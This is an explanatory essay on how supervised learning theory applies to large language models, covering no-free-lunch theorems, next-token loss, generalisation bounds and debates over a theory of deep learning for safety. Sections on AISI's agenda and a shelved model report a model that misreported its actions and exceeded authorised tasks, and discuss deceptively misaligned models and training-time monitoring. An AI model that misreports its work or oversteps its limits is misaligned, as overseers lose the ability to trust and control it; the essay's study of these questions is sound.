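# Supervised learning theory and large language models: what it explains about generalisation and what remains open

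## How training a language model is a supervised learning problem

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program fits a function to examples with known answers and then applies that function to new cases. Supervised learning theory is the mathematics of how many examples this takes and how well the function's performance on them predicts its performance on new cases. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, acquire most of their abilities from this kind of training. A language model is a neural network, which is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A developer adjusts these parameters until the network predicts well which piece of text comes next.

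Supervised learning theory predates large language models and fits them imperfectly. A model generalises when it performs well on cases outside its training examples. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), neural networks generalise better than the classical theories can guarantee or explain.

### Inputs, labels, loss and risk

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal as a toy example. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds. These three features are the *input*, x, and the *label*, y, is whether the bowl is tasty. Suppose someone has tasted and labelled six of the eight kinds. Those six pairs of input and label are the training examples. A learning algorithm is any procedure that takes them and returns a model f,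 a rule that assigns a label to each of the eight kinds.

A *loss* ℓ scores a single verdict, here 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The *training loss* is the average over the n training examples, and the *population risk* is the model's average loss over the whole distribution D from which its examples come:

training loss = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

population risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for pairs (x, y) from D

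The *generalisation gap* is population risk minus training loss. Suppose all eight kinds of bowl are equally common, and the model is right about the six tasted kinds and wrong about one of the other two. Its training loss is 0 and its population risk is 1/8, so its gap is 1/8. Nobody can compute population risk outside toy cases, because that would require the label of every possible input. Practitioners instead estimate it on a test set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training.

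A model can reach a low training loss without generalising. In an MIT lecture on generalisation, Isola describes a "filing cabinet" model, a lookup table that stores each training input with its label and returns a default answer for everything else. Its training loss is zero, but its population risk is usually high, unless the default is right for almost all inputs. A model that fits every training example exactly, including any noise in the labels, *interpolates* the data. Many neural networks that generalise well also interpolate their training data.

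### The no-free-lunch theorem

With six bowls tasted and two untasted, there are four ways to label the untasted bowls, all consistent with the training set. Any of the four could be the true labelling. Whichever one a model picks, it is right about both bowls in one case, right about one bowl in two cases, and wrong about both in the last. Averaged over the four cases, its error on the untasted bowls is (0 + ½ + ½ + 1)/4 = ½, the same as guessing by coin flip.

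David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s that if every way of labelling the inputs gets equal weight, every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly ½ on two-valued labels outside its training set. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. This conclusion depends heavily on the equal weights. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, following earlier critics, equal weights assume that examples carry no information about unseen cases. Learning is impossible under that assumption, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly. Wolpert replied that the user of an algorithm must show that the real world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that Wolpert must justify the uniform weighting, or putting any probabilities on possible worlds at all, and that he has not done so.

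Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that doesn't rely on an average. It states that for every learner there is some task on which it does badly although another learner would succeed. Suppose there are 2m inputs, every labelling of them is possible, and the training set has m examples. Then for any learning algorithm there is a distribution on which some function has zero risk, but the algorithm has a probability of at least 1/7 of returning a model with a risk of at least 1/8. This is because knowing the labels of one half of the inputs doesn't help predict the labels of the other half when every combination is possible. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalised the theorem, so only its relevance is in doubt.

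A learner therefore needs an *inductive bias*, which is anything that makes it choose one function over others that fit the training data equally well. The data were consistent with four labellings, so a learner that returns one of them has used something besides the data. Every learner has an inductive bias, and whether it helps or hurts depends on the target function. Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), expresses this as a formula in which a learner's performance is an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target function. Roughly, performance depends on how well the learner lines up with the targets that actually occur.

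For neural networks the alignment appears to be good, partly because of the data. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) observe that labels picked uniformly at random almost never have a short description: at most one random string in 512 has a description ten bits shorter than itself. Labels in real datasets are highly compressible, so the theorem's bad average comes almost entirely from patternless labellings that nobody trains models on. This resolves the paradox but does not identify the bias that networks have. In a textbook algorithm, the user states the bias by choosing a class of functions to search, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that learning guarantees should be read as relative to that choice. In a large network the class includes nearly every function, so a guarantee relative to it is of little use. The bias must come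 from the combination of architecture, starting parameters and update rule, which can all be inspected, although the preference they jointly produce is not written down anywhere.

### The next token as a label

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training example, the input is the context, meaning the tokens so far, and the label is the next token. The labels come from the text itself, so nobody has to annotate it. A document of 1,000 tokens yields 999 labelled examples.

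Language differs from the oatmeal in that the input does not settle the label. Many continuations are reasonable, so the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the right one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the context "So long and thanks for", after which their illustrative model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If the text continues with "all", the loss on this token is the negative logarithm of 0.44:

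−ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82

If the next token had been "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53. The average loss over many tokens is the *next-token loss*, also known as cross-entropy. Training uses gradient descent. For each parameter, software computes which small change would lower the loss on the current batch of text. It makes all those changes at once, then moves on to the next batch. If these changes raised the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.50, the loss on that token would fall from 0.82 to 0.69.

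The loss cannot fall to zero, because text is not fully predictable. If writers continued the phrase in the proportions 44, 33, 15 and 8 percent, a perfect model would still average a loss of 1.21 on it. This minimum loss is the entropy of the text. *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models* (2021) splits the rest of the loss into two classical parts, approximation error and estimation error. Approximation error remains because no setting of the parameters matches the true distribution exactly. Estimation error arises because the training sample is finite. A larger model lowers the approximation error but, for a fixed amount of text, raises the estimation error.

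With logarithms to base 2, the loss on "all" is 1.18. A file compressor that uses the model's probabilities needs about that many bits to store the token, a standard result that Goldblum and colleagues use. A model with a low next-token loss therefore compresses text well, and some of the strongest guarantees for language models depend on this fact.

Training a language model differs from textbook supervised learning in two ways. Most theorems assume that examples are independent, but successive tokens from one document are far from independent. The label is also sometimes a list of probabilities instead of a single token. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Google trained the 2B and 9B versions of its Gemma 2 model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The teacher's probabilities still serve as labels, so this is still supervised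 learning.

### Fine-tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model to predict raw text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further to act as an assistant, and these later stages fit the supervised setting to different degrees.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations fits the supervised learning framework completely. In this stage, which Jurafsky and Martin call instruction tuning, training continues on a dataset of questions and commands, each paired with a suitable response. The loss is still the next-token loss, and only the data distribution changes, from general text to example responses.

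Training a reward model, a network that scores answers, is also a supervised learning problem. The model usually learns from comparisons, where the input is a prompt with two candidate answers and the label is the one a human rater preferred. If the network scores the preferred answer one point above the other, the usual formula converts that margin into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73 that the rater would choose it, and the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. This is ordinary binary classification with noisy labels, since raters disagree.

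Reinforcement learning fits the supervised framework only partly. The model writes answers, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, but nobody supplies the correct token. More importantly for the theory, the examples come from the model being trained, called the policy, so each update to its parameters changes the data for the next update. If a model stops attempting a certain kind of proof, its training data will contain no more attempts at that proof, good or bad. This stage therefore lacks the fixed distribution over which population risk is defined as an average.

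The philosopher Rothschild argues in *The New Associationism* (unpublished draft, 4 June 2026) that supervised learning underlies most current AI. In this argument, labels provide evaluative feedback, a score on each output that shows how to correct it, and a person need not have written them. In language modelling, the labels come from the text itself, with almost no extra work. Diffusion image generators learn from pictures to which developers have added known amounts of noise, and the label is the noise. Game-playing is harder to treat this way, because a win or a loss comes only after many moves and does not show which of them were good. Temporal-difference learning, the method Rothschild discusses, turns much of the problem of choosing good moves into a prediction problem. It trains a network to predict how promising a position is, using either the final result or the network's own estimate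 a few moves later as the target.

Rothschild concedes that almost any problem can be given some evaluative signal, so the fact that this can be done is uninformative. He claims that a surprising number of problems turned out to be solvable in this form, though he mentions one exception. General-purpose networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of moving bodies without special scaffolding. His argument is persuasive as an account of the mechanism that supervised and reinforcement learning share, which is making small corrections by gradient descent to reduce a per-example loss. But it does not extend the theorems of supervised learning to reinforcement learning, because in temporal-difference learning the targets shift as the network's estimates shift, and the choice of moves still determines which positions come up. The theory of supervised learning therefore applies most directly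 to pretraining and to fine-tuning on fixed datasets, and only loosely to a model after heavy reinforcement learning.

### Many passes and single passes

Even within pretraining, language models differ from the networks that theorists have mostly studied. A typical experiment trains a network with millions of parameters on tens of thousands of images. Such a network is *overparameterised*, meaning that it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training examples. Bengio (2012) noted in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures* that training on a finite set usually takes many epochs, or passes over the whole set. After enough epochs, the network interpolates the training examples, and its training loss, now close to zero, no longer indicates its population risk.

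Most language models are trained on far more tokens than they have parameters. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) gives both counts for Pythia, a family of open research models, and *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gives them for several larger models. The last column is the ratio of the two counts.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Source of the counts |
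|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 160 million | 300 billion | about 1,870 | *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* |
| Pythia 410M | 410 million | 300 billion | about 730 | *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 8 trillion | about 890 | *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* |
| OLMo 2 32B | 32 billion | 6.5 trillion | about 200 | *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* |
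| Qwen3 32B | 32.8 billion | 36 trillion | about 1,100 | *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.6 billion | 15 trillion | about 210 | *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* |

These are all open models. OpenAI has not disclosed the corresponding numbers for GPT-4. A token count also doesn't show how often text was repeated during training. Pythia's 300 billion training tokens amounted to just under one epoch of the Pile, its text collection, or about 1.5 epochs of a version without duplicates. Other developers repeat some sources a few times, and researchers have fitted loss formulas to estimate how much this hurts the model. This is still far less repetition than a hundred passes over a small set of images.

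In a single pass the training loss means something different, and Bengio gives the short derivation. Write C(θ) = E[L(z, θ)] for the population risk of a model with parameters θ, where z is a random example. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

∂C/∂θ = E[∂L(z, θ)/∂θ]

When training text never repeats, the gradient computed on each new example is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of population risk. Training is then gradient descent on the quantity the developer cares about rather than on a proxy. The loss on each new batch is likewise an unbiased estimate of population risk, because the parameters do not yet depend on that batch, so it works as a small test set before the model trains on it. The running average of these losses tracks population risk closely.

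The loss on a batch can stand in for the loss on new data only if it is measured before the model is updated on that batch. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) compared how much one gradient step changed the loss on the batch used to compute the step, on the rest of the training set, and on the test set. The drop on the batch was much larger than the changes on the other two sets, which were nearly indistinguishable. From the second epoch onwards, the model has already been updated on every training example, so the loss on those examples no longer stands in for the loss on new data.

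*Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) shows that the average excess loss over an entire single-pass run equals the average of the excess losses that models would reach after 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n examples. Because this average includes the poor models from the start of the run, the recent part of the loss curve is a better guide to the final model than the whole-run average.

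*One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) states that overfitting does not occur in one-epoch training. This is nearly right for the average loss on new text, but too strong as a general rule. Web text contains duplicates, so a nominal single pass trains the model on some passages several times, and a finished model can have a lower loss on its training text than on comparable new text. In fine-tuning, the dataset is again small relative to the model, with perhaps a few thousand demonstrations for billions of parameters.

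### Three questions for the evidence

The small gap between training risk and population risk is puzzling for an overparameterised network trained for many passes, because the network could have simply memorised its training examples, and guarantees that hold for every function it can represent are too weak to rule that out. In a single pass, the gap is nearly zero by construction, and the puzzle is why the population risk, the loss on new text, falls so low when the training text covers a tiny fraction of possible contexts. Isola tried a rough check by giving a chatbot random lists of ten names from a stock of 30 fruits and asking how many were citrus. It answered correctly five times out of five. There are 30¹⁰, or roughly 590 trillion, such lists, and Isola put the training data of such systems at tens of trillions of examples. Five trials are only a classroom demonstration, but a lookup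 table would still be an unlikely explanation for the correct answers.

Theorists have mostly studied generalisation in the interpolation regime, where many functions reach the minimum training loss and the question is whether the one that training finds also has a low test loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that language models approach a "saturation regime", in which many functions reach the minimum test loss as well. Those functions agree wherever the training distribution puts appreciable weight but can differ anywhere else, so further testing on the same distribution would not tell them apart.

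Training loss does not determine how the learned function behaves under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training. The model that was wrong about one of the eight kinds of bowl had a population risk of 1/8. If a new cook serves only the two untasted kinds, equally often, the same model is wrong half the time, and another model with the same training loss could be wrong always or never. Every day, users of language models write prompts unlike anything in the training text.

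## Why some researchers call the theory urgent, and why others doubt it

Some researchers regard behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as a safety problem that only a better theory of learning can solve. A compact version of their case appears in AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. Training data fix a model's behaviour only on the inputs they cover.
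2. Many functions agree on those inputs and differ on others.
3. Tests sample only a small part of the inputs that a model will meet in use.
4. Therefore, assurance about untested inputs requires knowledge of the model's inductive bias, because the bias determines which of those functions training produces.

Some researchers call the theory urgent because they also believe that developers are already building very powerful systems this way. In AISI's view, a developer without a theory of training proceeds by trial and error and hopes to get the result it wants.

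### How well the premises hold

The untasted bowls of oatmeal illustrate the first premise, but the word "cover" is imprecise when applied to a language model, because the model answers most unfamiliar prompts sensibly. The premise is sound if it means that the data alone, without an inductive bias, determine nothing about inputs outside the training set.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that even if the data singled out one best function, training might settle on a simpler and slightly less accurate one. They base this on a theorem that Bayesian learners can favour the simpler solution while data are limited. As they acknowledge, gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so the mechanism is plausible but unproven for real networks. If real networks do behave this way, a more complete training set would not by itself solve the problem.

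The second premise is trivially true as a statement about which functions exist, but the evidence is mixed on whether training reaches functions that differ in important ways. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with quite different architectures that produce nearly identical images from the same random noise, so training seems to reach a much narrower range of functions than the data permit. But AISI points out that runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions, some of which memorise while others generalise, and language models with equal loss can also behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Even agreement between networks would be only partly reassuring, since networks with the same bias would share its faults.

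A short calculation shows what tests can and cannot do. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from real use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But with 100 million prompts a day, a rate just under that limit still means almost 30,000 failures daily. This is tolerable for clumsy summaries and intolerable for anything that could cause a disaster. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, which is rarely true of a new kind of model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had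 not captured, and it paused access.

AISI's worst case is a "deceptively misaligned" model, which behaves well throughout training but pursues harmful goals once deployed. More tests of the same sort would not expose it. Nobody knows how likely training is to produce such a model, which is one of the questions on the agenda.

The premises do not fully support the conclusion. They show that test results alone cannot give assurance about inputs unlike the tests, but knowledge of inductive bias is only one way to fill that gap. A developer could also examine the finished network's internal workings, as researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do, or limit what the model can do. AISI favours inductive bias because frontier models are hard to interpret in deployment. In doing so, it judges that research on inductive bias will produce useful results sooner than interpretability research,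 though both fields are immature.

### What the proponents want from a theory

In the part of its agenda on training dynamics, AISI asks for a way to predict the outcome of a training run. A few summary quantities might be enough for this, even though a network has billions of parameters. A developer could then see that a model was likely to develop a tendency to scheme, or that a certain learning-rate schedule would push it towards harmful behaviour, and intervene before paying for the rest of the run. AISI also asks whether such a theory could extend to reinforcement learning, where changes in the model alter the data it trains on.

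On inductive bias, AISI asks which choices of optimiser and architecture favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, how much depends on the random starting parameters, and whether models acquire most of their goal-like representations in critical periods of training. Its questions about off-distribution failure start from known cases such as the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". AISI objects that most current explanations of such failures were devised after the fact, and it asks for quantitative theories that could have predicted them. It also asks whether anyone can put a mathematical limit on how fast a model forgets safety constraints during further fine-tuning. These are good questions, but listing them doesn't show that learning theory can answer them.

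Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues start from alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. They observe that the main alignment methods, including instruction tuning and training on human preferences, work by changing the data a model learns from. The data shape the model's internal structure, which determines its behaviour. They compare this to industrial chemistry, where engineers control the ingredients and conditions to get the product they want. AI developers can likewise reach a target loss, but unlike the engineers, they do not know the model's other properties in advance.

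They want a mathematical account of each link in that chain. One line of work would give interpretability a statistical foundation, so that researchers could connect the structures they find in a network to how it generalises. The other, which they call patterning, would work out which patterns in the data produce which behaviour, so that developers could eventually program a model directly. They claim that this understanding is necessary for alignment. Their description of the chain shows why it would be useful, but not why it is necessary, and for that they argue mainly from the history of engineering.

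Simon and colleagues give scientific, practical and safety reasons for wanting a theory. The scientific reason is that technology has often led to theories that explain much more than the technology itself, as steam engines led to thermodynamics. The practical reason is that developers could replace costly trial and error with calculation. Their safety reason is more modest than the one in *You Are What You Eat*. Regulators cannot easily govern a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and a theory could identify the variables that matter and give interpretability firmer foundations.

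This programme is in some tension with the argument for urgency. Simon and colleagues foresee a theory that would predict coarse statistics of training and average-case performance, and they prefer accurate predictions of this kind to rigorous worst-case bounds. But the urgent cases are mostly rare, and a theory could predict a model's average loss very accurately without ruling out catastrophic answers.

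### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it showed less "laziness" when a task became difficult, and OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

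The reports do not establish whether training the model to persist also made it more likely to exceed its instructions, but a theory of inductive bias ought to let researchers predict such effects in advance. OpenAI learned of the regression by testing a model it had already trained. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. This suggests that OpenAI expected to fix the problem in the later stages of training, which supervised learning theory describes least well.

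The case supports the claim that developers cannot yet predict a model's behaviour from how it is trained. But the tests worked and the model stayed unreleased, so the case does not show that tests miss what matters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business. In November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional projects.

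### Safety cases for training runs

A day after the news about GPT-6.1, OpenAI published guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer, with safety cases as the long-term aim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI extends it from deployment to training because a model with access to tools can do damage before release.

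According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under the guidelines developers should clean the training datasets, using AI agents and manual review, and adjust the graders so that a model loses reward when it exploits a flaw in its environment. They should also attack their own sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models train, to find gaps. During a training run, they should monitor the model's actions live, with a system that can pause the run automatically, and keep records that nobody can alter. They should track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.

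None of these measures relies on a theory of generalisation. Cleaning the data and penalising exploits should make misbehaviour less likely, but nobody can calculate how far the effect carries over to new situations. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

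According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. The post states that OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it relies heavily on containment, including a ban on live internet access. Containment is a real but limited alternative to knowing the inductive bias. As a model gains broader access in deployment, the post explains, alignment becomes more important, and so does how the model behaves in untested situations.

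A later proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each in a series of capability thresholds. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is the exponential of the next-token loss, so a loss of 1.21 corresponds to a perplexity of about 3.4. By the second premise above, two models with the same perplexity can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. A perplexity threshold can therefore determine when safeguards are required, but it cannot show that they work. For the first threshold, OpenAI proposes to judge the safeguards by monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

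### Doubts and replies

Competent people have worked on a theory of neural networks for decades and still do not have one. Simon and colleagues reply that the practical success of deep learning is recent, that it has drawn in physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They also point out that researchers can now record every parameter and gradient in a large network and check a prediction quickly. This last point supports their case because earlier theorists lacked that ability. The others are closer to hopes, since the field could have more people and more time and still fail. Asking for patience also fits poorly with calling the theory urgent. Simon and colleagues expect a theory to settle their list of open questions within the next decade, whereas OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 in under three months.

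Sceptics also object that the networks theorists can solve exactly are far too simple to explain a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that building up to language models will take a long time, but they say that partial theories are already useful. Their evidence includes μP, a rule for adjusting a network's starting parameters and learning rates to its width. With this rule, a learning rate tuned cheaply on a narrow network stays close to the best one for a much wider network, whereas under the standard scheme the best rate falls as width grows. The example supports their argument, although the mathematics behind μP describes the limit of infinite width and does not fully explain why the rule works so well at practical sizes. It also concerns only the cost of training, and does not indicate whether a model will misreport its own actions.

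Honesty and respect for limits are high-level traits, and a theory of weights may be too fine-grained to capture them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* answers that neural networks, like living things, need study at several levels. It compares the theory of training to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. This concedes much of the objection. Simon and colleagues note that it is hard to write a mathematical function that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, and "deception" is hardly easier to define. They hope that interpretability will connect the levels, but they describe it as still largely qualitative.

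Another objection is that the field lacks a theory of data, not a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues answer that both are necessary, and the no-free-lunch theorem supports them, since performance depends on both the learner and the target. This is a good argument for a larger project, but it also makes the project harder. Researchers know some regularities of text, such as Zipf's law, by which word frequencies follow a power law, but they don't yet know what a theory of natural data would look like.

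If AI systems will soon do research better than people, human theorists may be wasting their time. Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI, but thezvi reports a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere that warns that the automation of AI research may be imminent. Simon and colleagues' better reply is that people who want to oversee AI systems need a theory they can understand, whoever discovers it. This supports keeping human experts in the field, but it does not show that they must produce the theory before AI does.

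Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues address the worry that the necessary understanding is out of reach. They cite the interpretable structure found in large language models using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into simpler components. This refutes the claim that nothing in such models is intelligible. They admit that the degree of understanding needed for safety may still be unattainable. For encouragement, they quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington on how the interior of the stars once seemed inaccessible, but this historical comparison offers only hope that such understanding can be reached.

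Perhaps the most practical doubt is that testing models directly takes less work than explaining them. Developers reached today's capabilities with almost no theory of generalisation, and they can fix faults as they find them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond with the example of the steam engine. Engineers built the first ones by tinkering, but as they raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and safety came to require thermodynamics. They add that nuclear reactors could not run safely without deep theory. The analogy gives a reason to distrust experience gained under milder conditions, but it does not show that a comparable theory of neural networks is available, or that it would arrive in time.

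The dispute over testing depends largely on whether developers can recover from the failures they miss. After its trouble with the long-running model, OpenAI concluded that iterative deployment, releasing models gradually and learning from what goes wrong, had proved its value. The company could pause access, build new tests and start again. AISI is concerned with settings where a single error could cause large-scale harm and a developer may not get a second attempt.

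## Guarantees that hold for every function, and why they fail for deep networks

Classical learning theory bounds the generalisation gap using only the number of training examples and a measure of how many functions the learner could have returned. The bound holds for all of these functions at once, a property called *uniform convergence*, so it holds for whichever one training produces.

### The bound for a finite class

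Take one function h, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and a loss between 0 and 1. Its losses on n independent examples are independent random numbers whose mean is the population risk R(h). Write R̂(h) for their average, the training loss. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an average falls short of the mean by t or more:

P[R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t] ≤ e^(−2nt²)

The inequality assumes a model fixed in advance, but training chooses the model because it does well on the training examples. Its losses on those examples are therefore no longer independent, and the inequality does not apply. A model that memorises the examples is the extreme case, since its training loss is zero whatever its population risk.

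The remedy is to require that no function in the class H has a large gap. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is the union bound. Summing over all |H| functions gives

P[some h in H has R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t] ≤ |H| e^(−2nt²)

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, an acceptable chance of failure, and solve for t:

t = √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

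With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H has a gap of at most t. Replacing |H| with 2|H| gives a two-sided version, which also covers functions that do worse on the training examples than on the population.

The bound depends on |H| only through its logarithm, so a larger class loosens it only a little. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label eight kinds of oatmeal. With 1,000 randomly chosen bowls and δ = 0.05, the bound is √((5.55 + 3.00)/2,000) ≈ 0.065, compared with 0.039 for a single function fixed in advance. With six bowls it is 0.84, which is nearly useless.

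### Infinite classes

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a shopper who sorts mangoes by colour and softness. If the shopper separates good mangoes from bad ones with a straight line on a chart of these two features, the hypothesis class H contains infinitely many lines, so ln|H| is infinite. But many lines label any given set of mangoes identically. A hundred mangoes have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible labellings, and straight lines can produce at most 9,902 of them.

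The *VC dimension* of a class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For lines on a chart it is three. Lines can produce all eight labellings of three mangoes that are not in a row, but any four mangoes have some labelling that no line can produce. If the four form a square, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Once the number of examples n exceeds the VC dimension d, the number of achievable labellings grows only polynomially with n, and a bound of order √(d ln n / n) replaces the bound for finite classes.

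For two-valued labels, a class of functions has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that this theorem concerns the simplicity of the class, not of the individual functions in it. A class with few parameters can still have an infinite VC dimension, as the curves sin(αx) do with their single adjustable parameter, α.

*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class of functions can match random labels on the inputs at hand, instead of on the worst possible set. To calculate it, we label each input +1 or −1 by coin toss, find the function in the class that agrees best with the labels, and average the agreement over many rounds of tosses. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Population risk exceeds training loss by at most a multiple of this number, plus a small term that depends on δ. If a class can match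 any sequence of tosses, its complexity is 1 and the bound is *vacuous*, meaning no stronger than what is true of any model.

### A million parameters and 50,000 examples

A network on a computer belongs to a finite class, because each parameter takes up a fixed number of bits. One million 32-bit parameters allow at most 2^32,000,000 different networks, so ln|H| is about 32,000,000 × 0.693, or 22.2 million. With 50,000 examples, the bound is

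√(22,200,000 / 100,000) ≈ 15

on a gap that cannot exceed 1. A developer would need 11 million examples to bring the bound down to 1, and 1.1 billion to reach 0.1. With only 50,000 examples, a bound of 0.1 is possible for a network of about 44 parameters.

The count is crude, so it doesn't prove on its own that the approach is hopeless. Many parameter settings compute the same function, and the functions that training can reach may form a much smaller class.

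### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether commonly used networks were too limited to memorise their data. They used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes such as cats and trucks. They trained networks on these images with the true labels, then with every label replaced by a random one, keeping the settings the same. The networks were small versions of two image-recognition designs, Inception and AlexNet, and plain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with one or three hidden layers. The table gives accuracy in percent, with no explicit regularisation. Guessing would score 10.

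| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

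Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, this comes to 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has.

*Explicit regularisation*, meaning deliberate measures against overfitting, did not explain the good results on true labels. Weight decay penalises large parameters, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images. The small Inception network reached 89.05% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set with both measures and 85.75% with neither. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80% without these two measures and dropout, which disables random units during training. That is still far above the 0.1% that guessing would achieve. Regularisation also did not generally prevent memorisation. The ImageNet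 network still fitted 91% of the random labels with dropout and weight decay. AlexNet was an exception, as it failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 with weight decay.

These results make a class-wide bound useless because such a bound does not depend on the true labels. The finite-class and VC bounds depend only on the class and the number of examples, and Rademacher complexity replaces the labels with coin tosses, so the same bound must hold for both training runs. On random labels, Inception had a training error of 0 and a test error of about 90%, so a valid bound must allow a gap of about 90 percentage points between training and test error. On the true labels, the training error was also 0 and the test error was 14%, but the bound guarantees only a test error of at most about 90%, which guessing achieves.

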